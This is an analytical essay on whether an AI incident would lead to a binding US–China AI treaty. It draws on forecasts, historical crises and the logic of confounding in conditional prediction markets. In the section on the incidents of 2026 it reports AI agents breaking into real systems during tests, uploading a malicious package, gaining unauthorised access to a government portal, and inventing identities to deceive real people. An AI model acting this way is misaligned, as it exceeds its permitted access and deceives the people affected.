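The estimate that an incident would triple the chance of a treaty is by far the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from a handful of people in 2023 who were considering American policy and a much looser trigger. If an incident only doubled the chance, P(T|I) would be 9% to 16%. If it multiplied the chance by five, P(T|I) would be 18% to 32%. Even in that optimistic case, a treaty would be less likely than not after an incident, unless the Metaculus forecasts of P(T) are badly wrong.

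The panel's forecast of government action looks more hopeful, but it concerns an easier step than a treaty, since action by one government would be enough. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. These forecasts are not conditional on an incident.

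Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to an existing law, the EU's AI Act, which included powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release. If they are right, a disaster might lead first to rules on deployment, with limits on development coming later, if at all.

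Some panelists gave a low probability to AI killing more than 10% of humanity because they expected smaller warning events to bring protective rules first. Their forecasts of catastrophe therefore depend on an unstated estimate of how governments respond to incidents. The institute could ask for that estimate directly, most naturally in a future wave on security and geopolitics, a subject it has already covered once.

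### Capability milestones

Almost no published forecast gives the probability of a treaty if AI reaches a capability milestone. Guest's 40% estimate is perhaps the closest, since a risk awareness moment could come from an impressive new model as well as from an accident. But the estimate is conditional on governments already being alarmed, and doesn't account for the chance that they would see the milestone as a reason to race.

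The panel's ninth wave includes forecasts that depend on AI progress, though none about a treaty. If progress is slow until 2030, the median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050, and a 2% chance by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%. Panelists on both sides argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. A milestone may therefore strengthen the reasons for a treaty while shortening the time to negotiate one, and the panel's forecasts do not measure which effect would be larger.

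Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is closer in design. Its 33 questions are about the world five years after AGI arrives, and most also assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected that five years after AGI, about 40% of Americans would be in work and the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year. They put the chance of human extinction at 1%.

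*Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 6%, with 59 forecasters. In October 2026, 41 forecasters gave a 1% chance that an AI windfall clause, a company's promise to share extraordinarily large profits from AI, would be activated. Such a clause would be a kind of binding commitment, but companies make it, and it covers their profits rather than what they may build.

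Adding a treaty question to this series would take little extra work. The question should be whether a treaty is in force at the end of the five years, so that one signed before AGI also counts.

### The estimates side by side

The table leaves out forecasts in which the policy is the condition, such as Samotsvety's on a draft AI treaty. It also leaves out a pair on Metaculus, in which 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if three AI companies constrained capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they did not. The companies did not constrain capabilities, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast.

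| Source and date | Estimate | Who answered | Relation to P(T\|I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred, 2023 | US compute restrictions by 2025: 30% after a moderate catastrophe, 10% without | 5 or 6 people on average | Conditional, but on domestic policy |
| Aldred, 2023 | US–China transparency treaty by 2030: 16% | 5 or 6 people on average | Unconditional, no limits required |
| Guest, 2023 | Successful negotiations after a risk awareness moment: 40%, taking about four years | One researcher | Closest, but the trigger is alarm and there is no deadline |
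| Follow-up to Guest, 2023 | Enough time for an agreement: at least 40% | One author | Timing only |
| Metaculus, 2023–24 | US–China AI treaty by 2025: 1% if the US acts against TikTok, 5% if not | 11 forecasters | Conditional, but no AI trigger |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | US and China party to a treaty: 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | 22 forecasters | Unconditional, monitoring counts |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | US and China sign a treaty: 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 | 26 forecasters | Unconditional, monitoring counts |
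| Metaculus, October 2025 | Insufficient response if AI kills over a million people: 78% | 34 forecasters | Conditional, but on the quality of policy |
| Manifold, March 2026 | Moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033: 23% | 9 traders | Unconditional, possible without China |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029: 9% | 144 forecasters | Unconditional |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | US–China treaty limiting AGI before 2030: 5% | 110 forecasters | Unconditional |
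| Metaculus, July 2026 | New AI safety organisation with three G7 members before 2029: 35% | 86 forecasters | Unconditional, no limits required |
| Brandt and Segal, April–June 2026 | Accident makes governance more coherent: over 70% agree, 9% expect minimal effect | 362 responses, not all complete | Direction only |
| Brandt and Segal, April–June 2026 | Coherence of governance in 2035: average 32 out of 100 | 362 responses, not all complete | Unconditional, not a probability |
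| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Major AI-driven harm by 2050: 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | Expert panel | P(I) only |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts an AI release by 2030: 50% | Expert panel | Unconditional, one government is enough |
| will_aldred, 2024 | An AI company is a military power five years after AGI: 6% | 59 forecasters | Conditional on a milestone, but not about a treaty |

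## How often crises have led to binding agreements, and how fast

Chernobyl is the standard example of a disaster that quickly produced treaties. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments opened two conventions for signature in Vienna. The Convention on Early Notification obliges a state to warn others of a nuclear accident that could harm them, and the Convention on Assistance sets out how states help each other afterwards. Neither limits how anyone builds or runs a reactor, so AI treaties of the same kind would not count as binding limits.

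The historical base rate, meaning how often binding limits followed comparable shocks, gives forecasters a starting point that does not depend on anyone's guess about AI. It is also a separate check on the published forecasts, which put P(T|I) for the model question at very roughly 12% to 23%, assuming an incident triples the chance of a treaty.

### Six shocks and what followed

The same few cases recur in discussions of AI warning shots. Treaties are dated by their signature or opening for signature, except the pandemic agreement, which is dated by its adoption by the World Health Assembly.

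| Shock | What followed | Time | Binding? | Limits the dangerous activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 16–28 October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline, 20 June 1963 | 8 months | Yes | No |
| | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 9 months | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Safety reviews at a country's request, from 1982 | About 3 years | No | No |
| Ozone hole, published 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | Yes | Yes |
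| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, 26 September 1986 | 5 months | Yes | No |
| | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 20 September 1994 | 8 years 5 months | Yes | Partly |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | Action plan on nuclear safety, September 2011 | 6 months | No | No |
| COVID-19, WHO emergency declared 30 January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 20 May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | Yes, once in force | No |

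The two treaties that clearly set limits are narrower than their reputations suggest. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but both superpowers kept testing underground for decades. The Montreal Protocol originally required only a freeze followed by a 50% cut in CFCs, which destroy ozone, though governments later tightened it. Both treaties would still count as binding limits under the model question's rules.

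The Convention on Nuclear Safety is harder to classify. It requires states to upgrade unsafe plants or, if they can't, to shut them down as soon as practically possible, but it has no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but the effort ended in February 2015 with a non-binding declaration. The pandemic agreement covers preparedness and the sharing of pathogens and medicines. It does not limit research that could start a pandemic, and the United States stayed out.

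Both limits took longer to reach than the table suggests. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban since October 1958, and a draft of a partial ban had been put forward two months before the missile crisis. Work on an ozone treaty began under the UN Environment Programme in January 1982, and states signed a framework convention without limits in March 1985, before the discovery of the ozone hole was published. Each treaty took about five years from the first talks to the first limit, and the shock came near the end of that period.

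A forecast of the time from an incident to an AI treaty should therefore account for how far negotiations had got when the incident occurred. If the two governments had to start from nothing, even the six years that the model question allows after an early incident might barely be enough.

### From the table to a probability

Two of the six shocks led to a binding limit within three years, a base rate of 33%. Six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A forecaster who started with no view of the true rate and treated the cases as independent should be 90% confident that it lies between about 13% and 66%. That range is too narrow, because half of the cases are accidents at nuclear power stations and so are not independent.

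The choice of cases and criteria moves the figure a great deal:

| Cases and criterion | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All six, binding limits within three years | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| All six, any binding agreement within three years | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| All six, binding limits within nine years | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Without the missile crisis, which was a confrontation and not an accident | 1 of 5 | 20% |
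| Nuclear power accidents only | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| All six plus five less famous shocks | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| All six, if the US and China must both sign within three years | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The last row makes the historical record look worse than it is. China refused to sign the test ban and joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1991, but the rival whose signature mattered most in those years was the Soviet Union, which signed both.

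The five less famous shocks are the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, SARS in 2003, the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Only Lockerbie led to a binding limit in time. In March 1991, just over two years after the bombing, states signed a convention that bans making plastic explosives without a detectable chemical marker. SARS led to revised health regulations in 2005, which are binding but mostly concern reporting and response. Bhopal, which killed thousands, led to a labour convention on industrial accidents after eight and a half years.

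### Why famous cases mislead

A treaty helps make a crisis famous, so estimates based on remembered crises can overstate how often crises lead to treaties. Suppose that 100 serious shocks occurred and 10 of them led to binding limits. If people remember half of the shocks that led to limits but only a tenth of the others, they remember 5 that did and 9 that didn't. They would then estimate a base rate of 36%, although the true rate is 10%.

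The same reasoning can be used to estimate the true success rate from the six cases, which contain 2 successes and 4 failures. If successes are three times as likely to be remembered, the 4 failures represent 12 actual failures, and the rate falls to 2 in 14, or 14%. If they are five times as likely, it falls to 2 in 22, or 9%. Nobody knows the right multiplier, but it is surely above one. The longer list has the same bias, since it also includes only events that someone remembered.

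The low severity threshold also makes a treaty less likely. The model question's trigger can be as small as 50 deaths, and disasters of that size are common. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes are a fairly good analogue for an AI accident. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. National regulators and the manufacturer dealt with the fault without needing a treaty. Most airliner crashes, mine explosions and factory fires that kill 50 people have no effect on international law.

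An AI disaster might frighten governments more than a plane crash with the same death toll, because it would be new and people would see it as a sign of worse to come. Three Mile Island killed nobody outright and still changed nuclear policy in the United States. So the base rate for AI should be higher than the rate for ordinary accidents, but lower than the rate for famous crises. A reasonable starting estimate for binding limits within three years is about 10%, and anything from 5% to 20% is defensible. The model question allows up to six years, but the extra time barely raises the estimate, because none of the six shocks led to its first binding limit between its third and sixth year.

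This is close to the range derived from the forecasts. The match is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters probably already knew about Chernobyl and the Montreal Protocol, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

### What the successful cases had in common

The political scientist John Kingdon explained policy change as the meeting of three "streams": a problem that has become impossible to ignore, a workable solution that experts already have, and favourable politics. When all three coincide, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and somebody has to push a proposal through it. Kingdon developed the idea from American domestic policy. A treaty is harder because windows have to be open in at least two countries at once.

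Comparing the cases suggests five more specific conditions: an existing institution, a clear cause, cross-border harm, aligned interests and a ready-to-use solution.

The response to Chernobyl shows how an existing institution can speed up agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member, so Western states and Moscow did not first have to agree on where to negotiate. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Government experts turned these into two draft conventions in under four weeks in the summer of 1986.

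Clear causes and cross-border harm help to explain why Chernobyl led to binding international agreements and Three Mile Island did not. Three Mile Island released negligible radiation, and it exposed failures in American regulation that the United States could fix alone. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Scandinavia and Germany, and its source was indisputable. Workers at a Swedish plant detected it before the Soviet government acknowledged the accident. The origin of COVID-19 is still contested, and the United States and China spent much of the pandemic blaming each other. The World Health Organization had the expertise and counted nearly every state as a member, but this was not enough to produce a quick agreement.

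Interests and solutions mattered most in the ozone case. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dropped its opposition to international controls once it expected to sell substitutes. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, but its secretary of state, George Shultz, pressed for a strong treaty. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, brokered the compromises. The treaty used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out.

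These conditions are plausible, but they fit the cases partly because people chose them after seeing the outcomes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so six cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. The pattern also doesn't prove that the shocks caused the treaties, since the earlier developments that made an agreement possible might have produced one anyway.

The conditions also explain whether states reach an agreement better than they explain whether it sets limits. Chernobyl met almost all of them, but within three years it had led only to duties to warn of accidents and to help after them. In the cases of the test ban and the Montreal Protocol, states also had an alternative that let them keep most of what they valued. Nuclear powers could test underground, and industry could use other refrigerants. In 1986 there was no comparable substitute for the electricity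 from existing reactors.

A government that believes its security depends on staying ahead in AI has no obvious substitute for training more capable systems. A cap on training runs therefore looks much less likely than a narrow first treaty on some use of AI that neither side much wants. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would fit, and it would meet the model question's definition.

### The case that an AI incident would bring limits

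Many politicians still think extreme risks from AI sound like science fiction. After a disaster, they would be debating an event with victims, a date and an investigation, rather than a prediction. Most of the foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected an accident to make governance more coherent.

Some of the preparation that helped in 1986 and 1987 is also under way for AI. Researchers have drafted treaty texts and verification methods, several countries have public institutes that test AI models, and Washington and Beijing have begun to talk. Industry's position has also shifted. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic all called for stricter regulation of frontier AI in September 2026, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that this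 would require US-Chinese cooperation. DuPont had a commercial motive for changing its position, because it had another product to sell. AI companies lack that motive, but their calls for regulation still make industry less of an obstacle.

Shocks can also build on each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators worldwide copied the model. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and the test ban within a year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. A forecaster who looks only at the three years after a single incident will miss this kind of progress. A second AI disaster might lead to a binding agreement even if the first did not, because the first had left behind an institution or a draft.

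### The case that it would not

People might not blame AI for an incident it helped cause. If a terrorist used a language model to help design a virus, the virus might not show it. Investigators would have to find the conversations, which could be spread across several accounts and models or exist only on the terrorist's computer. The company that ran the model might have deleted the records or prefer not to look.

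People can also blame an enemy instead of the AI it used. When cyberattacks disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, suspicion fell on Iran. Even if investigators had proved that AI carried out most of the attack, the public might have been angrier with the attacker than with the tool. An attack on American infrastructure by China, or one that Washington attributed to China, would make it harder for the two countries to start negotiations. After an incident involving armed robots or drones, people might criticize only the manufacturer or the police force that used them, and not the companies that train the underlying models.

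Even an incident that everyone attributes to AI can strengthen the case for spending more on AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude Code tool to run most of a hacking campaign, and argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence. After a pandemic, governments would want AI to find vaccines. Ukraine says its ground robots are destroyed in place of soldiers, which makes other armies want them.

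If AI-assisted attacks increase gradually, people may get used to them, and no single attack may force a decision. People also learn little from events they already expected. A cyberattack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. Neither that attack nor the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to a treaty. The Colonial Pipeline attack was far more memorable because it caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls.

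For a treaty to follow an incident, governments would have to attribute the incident to AI, treat it as a shared danger, prefer limits to defence, and agree on a text with their main rival before the forecast's deadline. If each step had a 60% chance given the ones before it, all four would have about a 13% chance of happening. Splitting a forecast into steps can make almost anything look improbable, and governments might reach a treaty by another route, such as a trade deal. Still, anyone who expects a treaty to follow most incidents by this route must give the four steps an average probability above 84%.

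The two cases differ mainly on whether governments would see the disaster as something AI did to everyone or something a rival did with AI. This was less of an obstacle after Chernobyl because the Soviet Union both caused the accident and suffered most from it, and no one thought building another reactor would protect them from fallout.

### The incidents of 2026

In the most recent case, Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google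 confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* adds that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June, and that an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved.

These incidents fall far short of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the model question's trigger has not occurred. They could still reasonably count as a warning shot, which has no such threshold. Two months after the first disclosure, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. This looks like a success for the theory, but it may not be one.

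The dates mostly contradict that reading. In Beijing in May, President Trump and President Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The last official round had taken place in May 2024, under President Biden (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). On 21 July, nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure, the Washington Examiner relayed a Reuters report that the talks would come before Xi's visit to the United States, planned for 24 September (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The dialogue therefore cannot have been a response to the disclosed test incidents.

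The incident channel is a better candidate because it appeared in public only after the disclosures. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). But he cited the need for transparency between the two leading AI powers, not a particular incident. Neither China's official list of results (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026) nor the White House's wording on the channel mentions a past incident. Xiao, an academic at Tsinghua University, did cite the growing number of incidents as a reason to talk. The disclosures may well have influenced officials who never said so in public.

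### What the two governments committed to

Washington and Beijing issued separate statements on the results of their September summit. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". China's list of eight "deliverables and understandings" includes the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written just before the statements came out, describes the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement", and nothing in the statements contradicts this.

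Like the 2026 U.S.-China channel, the 1963 hotline was only a communication channel, and the agreement that created it was titled a "memorandum of understanding". But American and Soviet representatives signed a single text, with an annex on cables and equipment, and it took effect the same day. By contrast, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the 2026 channel. By 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no public statement had explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

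Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement, only that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The reported agreement is best disregarded until a text is published.

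The next day, in an interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent said of military AI that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is the only one of the year's commitments that would restrict a use of AI. But it is one side's oral summary, is worded with "should", and doesn't define "major" or "involved".

The table shows whether each commitment meets a strict standard and a loose one. The strict standard is the model question's definition of a treaty that sets binding limits. The loose standard covers any agreement between the two governments that controls or monitors AI, whatever its legal form.

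| Commitment | Form | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Separate statements, September | No | No, it only provides for talks |
| AI incident channel | Separate statements, September | No | Possibly, if reporting incidents counts as monitoring |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Promise to conclude one, September | No | No, it does not concern AI specifically |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Expectation in a speech by Bessent, 10 November | No | No |
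| "Minimum guardrails" | Press report, 19 November | No | Unclear without a text |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Oral account by Bessent, 20 November | No | Probably |

The Metaculus questions on a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development fall between these standards. Their wording covers a wide range of content but still requires a treaty, so none of the six commitments should count.

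The politics of 2026 also differed from those of 1987. Before the September summit, Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering designed to help the United States. The tone had softened by the summit, but *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent's planned dialogue involved no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent, the official in charge of the talks, also argued for more AI as protection, calling the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous"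 Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

This case should not be counted in the base rate yet, because the three years from the first disclosure run until July 2029. Four months after the Cuban missile crisis, there was still no hotline or test ban. If the three years pass without binding limits, the rate for the famous cases falls from 2 in 6 to 2 in 7, or 29%. If the United States and China turn their understanding on military AI into a signed, binding agreement, the rate rises to 3 in 7, or 43%, and forecasters will have to decide whether incidents in a test environment helped bring it about. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

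## Why a higher conditional probability does not show that a crisis causes cooperation

A forecaster can think a treaty is twice as likely after an AI incident as without one and still believe that incidents have no effect on governments. These beliefs are consistent if a third factor, called a confounder, makes both the incident and the treaty more likely. The pace of AI progress is an obvious candidate. Fast progress puts powerful systems into use before anyone understands them well, which makes incidents more likely. It also gives governments reasons to negotiate that have nothing to do with any incident, such as alarming test results.

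Suppose that a fast-progress world and a slow-progress world are equally likely. In the fast world, an incident has a 60% chance and a treaty 30%. In the slow world, the chances are 10% and 5%. Within each world the two events are independent, so an incident does nothing to bring about a treaty. In 2,000 futures, the results are:

| | Futures | Treaties | Chance of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world, incident | 600 | 180 | 30% |
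| Fast world, no incident | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Slow world, incident | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Slow world, no incident | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| All futures with an incident | 700 | 185 | 26% |
| All futures without an incident | 1,300 | 165 | 13% |

A treaty is almost 14 percentage points more likely in futures with an incident than in those without one, even though incidents have no effect on whether states sign. The gap arises because 86% of the futures with an incident are in the fast world, where treaties are more likely, compared with 31% of those without one. A forecaster who sees an incident can therefore infer that they are probably in the fast world.

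The 26% is still a correct forecast. Someone who learns only that an incident has happened should raise their estimate of a treaty from 17.5% to 26%. But it doesn't answer the question of what would happen if an incident struck and everything else stayed the same. Statisticians write that probability as P(T|do(I)), where "do" means that something from outside brings the incident about, whatever the state of the world. Here it is:

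P(T|do(I)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

P(T|do(not I)) is also 17.5%, so the causal effect is zero. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (philh, 2024) explains that a conditional market estimates what happens in worlds where the condition holds, not what would happen if someone made it hold.

A group that drafts treaty text for use after a shock can plan with the 26%, whether or not shocks cause treaties. But a group that wants to stage a frightening demonstration needs to know the causal effect, and so does a regulator who worries that preventing small accidents will delay a treaty. In this example, neither staging the demonstration nor preventing the accidents would change the probability of a treaty.

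A confounder can explain only a limited difference in probability. The earlier estimate of P(T|I) for the model question assumed that an incident has about a 10% chance and triples the chance of a treaty. In the most extreme case, every incident and every treaty occurs in the fast world. If that world has a 50% chance, then out of 100 futures it contains all 10 with an incident and 40 of the 90 without one (44.4%). A treaty can then be at most 2.25 times as likely with an incident as without one (100/44.4). For the pace of progress alone to triple the chance, the fast world would need a probability of 40% or less, even on these extreme assumptions. A rarer state of the world, such as fast progress combined with careless companies, could more easily account for the whole gap.

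### Other ways the gap can mislead

A treaty can also prevent the incident. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 futures the two countries sign early in 2027, and the treaty prevents any incident. In each of the other 900, an incident has a 20% chance and a later treaty has a 10% chance, independently of each other. Then 18 of the 180 futures with an incident have a treaty, or 10%. Of the 820 without an incident, 172 have one, or 21%. Incidents would appear to make governments less cooperative, but the difference arises because the early treaties prevented incidents.

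Leaving out signatures from early 2027 restores the correct answer, 10% in both cases. Treaties signed while incidents are still possible are harder to sort, because a future without an incident has no incident date to compare them with. A question writer can avoid this problem by making the trigger window short and starting the treaty window after it, for example by counting incidents only in the first three months of 2027 and signatures only after that. But if an incident has a 10% chance over three years, it has less than a 1% chance in any one quarter, so Metaculus would almost always annul the "if yes" forecast.

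Questions that make the treaty the condition have the same weakness. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, gives the example of a useless climate treaty that passes because rising emissions have frightened voters. Emissions are then more likely to rise in worlds with the treaty than in worlds without it. Forecasters might also expect more AI catastrophes in worlds with a strict treaty, simply because governments would sign one when the danger was greatest.

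An incident can also reveal how dangerous AI already was. The same essay discusses a 2022 Manifold market that put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, against an implied 5.4% if it did not. Enforcing the zone could lead to a clash with Russian aircraft, but declaring it would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to escalate in other ways.

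Whether an AI incident causes a treaty depends on who learns from it. If governments learn from a disaster that AI is dangerous and sign for that reason, the incident caused the treaty, as a warning shot is supposed to. If officials already knew of the danger from classified tests and were preparing to sign, only outside forecasters learn anything. They raise their estimate of the probability of a treaty, even though the incident did not make one more likely.

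Conflict between the United States and China can distort the gap in the other direction. It makes AI-enabled attacks more likely and treaties less likely, so it can hide a real effect. Suppose that calm and conflict are equally likely, and that an incident adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a treaty in both:

| | Futures | Incidents | Treaty if incident | Treaty if no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
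| Calm | 1,000 | 100 | 40% | 30% |
| Conflict | 1,000 | 400 | 15% | 5% |
| Together | 2,000 | 500 | 20% | 20% |

The probability of a treaty given a disaster equals its probability given no disaster. A reader would conclude that governments ignore AI disasters, even though a disaster makes a treaty more likely in each of these futures.

A broad trigger causes a similar problem because it averages different events. Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance without an incident. A pure accident might raise it to 25%, while an attack that Washington blames on Beijing might lower it to 1%. P(T|I) is then 13% if half of the incidents are accidents, but 7% if only a quarter are. The difference from the 10% baseline changes from plus 3 points to minus 3, although governments' reaction to each kind of event has not changed. Separate questions about accidents and attacks would show the two reactions, but each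 question would have a rarer trigger.

### The dispute over markets that guide decisions

Most of the literature on this problem concerns conditional markets as a way to choose policies. Hanson's 2002 slides use the example of whether to move American troops. Traders price the chance of war with and without the move, and the government compares the two prices. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) argues that people who recommend policies because regressions suggest those policies will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from markets. *My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026) still ranks decision markets first among his ideas by expected impact.

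Prices from an election market show why comparing conditional forecasts can mislead. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) reports that in January 2004 traders expected the Democrats to win 55% of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards for president, and 50% if they nominated John Kerry. But Edwards had only a 15% chance of the nomination, and a comeback would probably have required a brilliant campaign or a shift in public opinion towards his message, either of which would also have helped him in the general election. The higher forecast therefore did not show that the party would win more votes by choosing him, since he might have lacked those advantages if it had picked him because of the price.

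*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) constructs a case in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, yet the conditional probability of an attack is 1/3 under one candidate and 1/4 under the other. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (dynomight) compares conditional market prices to health statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A trader betting on a stranger's death should use the 56% figure even if vitamin D has no effect on mortality.

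The same essay argues that letting market prices determine the decision doesn't help. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After trading closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds trades on the other. Traders should pay more for coin B, although it is slightly less likely to land heads, because if someone discovers before the close that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and their trades will be refunded. Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed a day before the close which way coin B always landed. Before then, traders had bid its price far above coin A's.

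Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. In the coin experiment, prices were correct by the time the market closed. Hanson writes in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack, for instance when a company's board knows more about its chief executive than traders do. He considers serious cases rare and suggests letting the decision makers trade, announcing exactly when they will decide, and randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes they would otherwise adopt. dynomight objects that Hanson does not state which assumptions would make prices converge on the causal probability.

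Formal work has mostly examined a different danger, that forecasters will lie to influence the decision. In an example from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, a manager will hire whichever of two developers the market rates more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. So the expert raises A's forecast to 70% and lowers B's below that, the manager hires the worse developer, and the expert collects the reward.

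Othman and Sandholm had proved that no scoring rule can prevent this if the manager always picks the option that looks best. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises their work, even a neutral trader who knows everything may profit from steering the decision to a worse option. Chen and colleagues showed that honest forecasting can be every expert's best strategy for a single prediction if, and only if, every option has some chance of being chosen. Their simplest method divides an expert's score by the probability that the manager would choose the option that was picked. If the manager picks an option 5% of the time, its scores are multiplied by 20 to make up for the times they don't count. The organiser can lose more when the random choice is rarer.

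dynomight proposed a practical version of random choice in 2022. The decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker does as they like. On 20, a coin flip decides and the bets stand. Traders then have to forecast what the policy would do if chance imposed it. A comment on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, a defence of decision markets, suggests running 1,000 markets at once and letting only a randomly chosen one count, so that traders can use the same money in all of them.

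### When nobody chooses the condition

Part of this dispute doesn't apply to AI accidents. No one uses a market price to decide whether a power grid fails, so forecasters can't gain by talking up the accident as the expert talked down developer B. dynomight's essay also includes a proof that no payout formula can always make traders bid their true beliefs, but the proof assumes that the market cancels bets when the price falls below a threshold. An incident question cancels forecasts based on whether the incident happens, not on the price, so a proper scoring rule can still reward honest forecasts of P(T|I).

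Confounding remains, and Hanson's remedies don't help because they all need a decision maker, such as a board, that can trade on what it knows or announce the timing of its decision. Nobody plays that role in an accident. Whether one happens depends on how companies deploy and secure their systems, and traders know only part of this. The conditional and causal estimates should therefore usually differ by Hanson's criterion, so his view that the problem is rare gives little reassurance about AI incidents.

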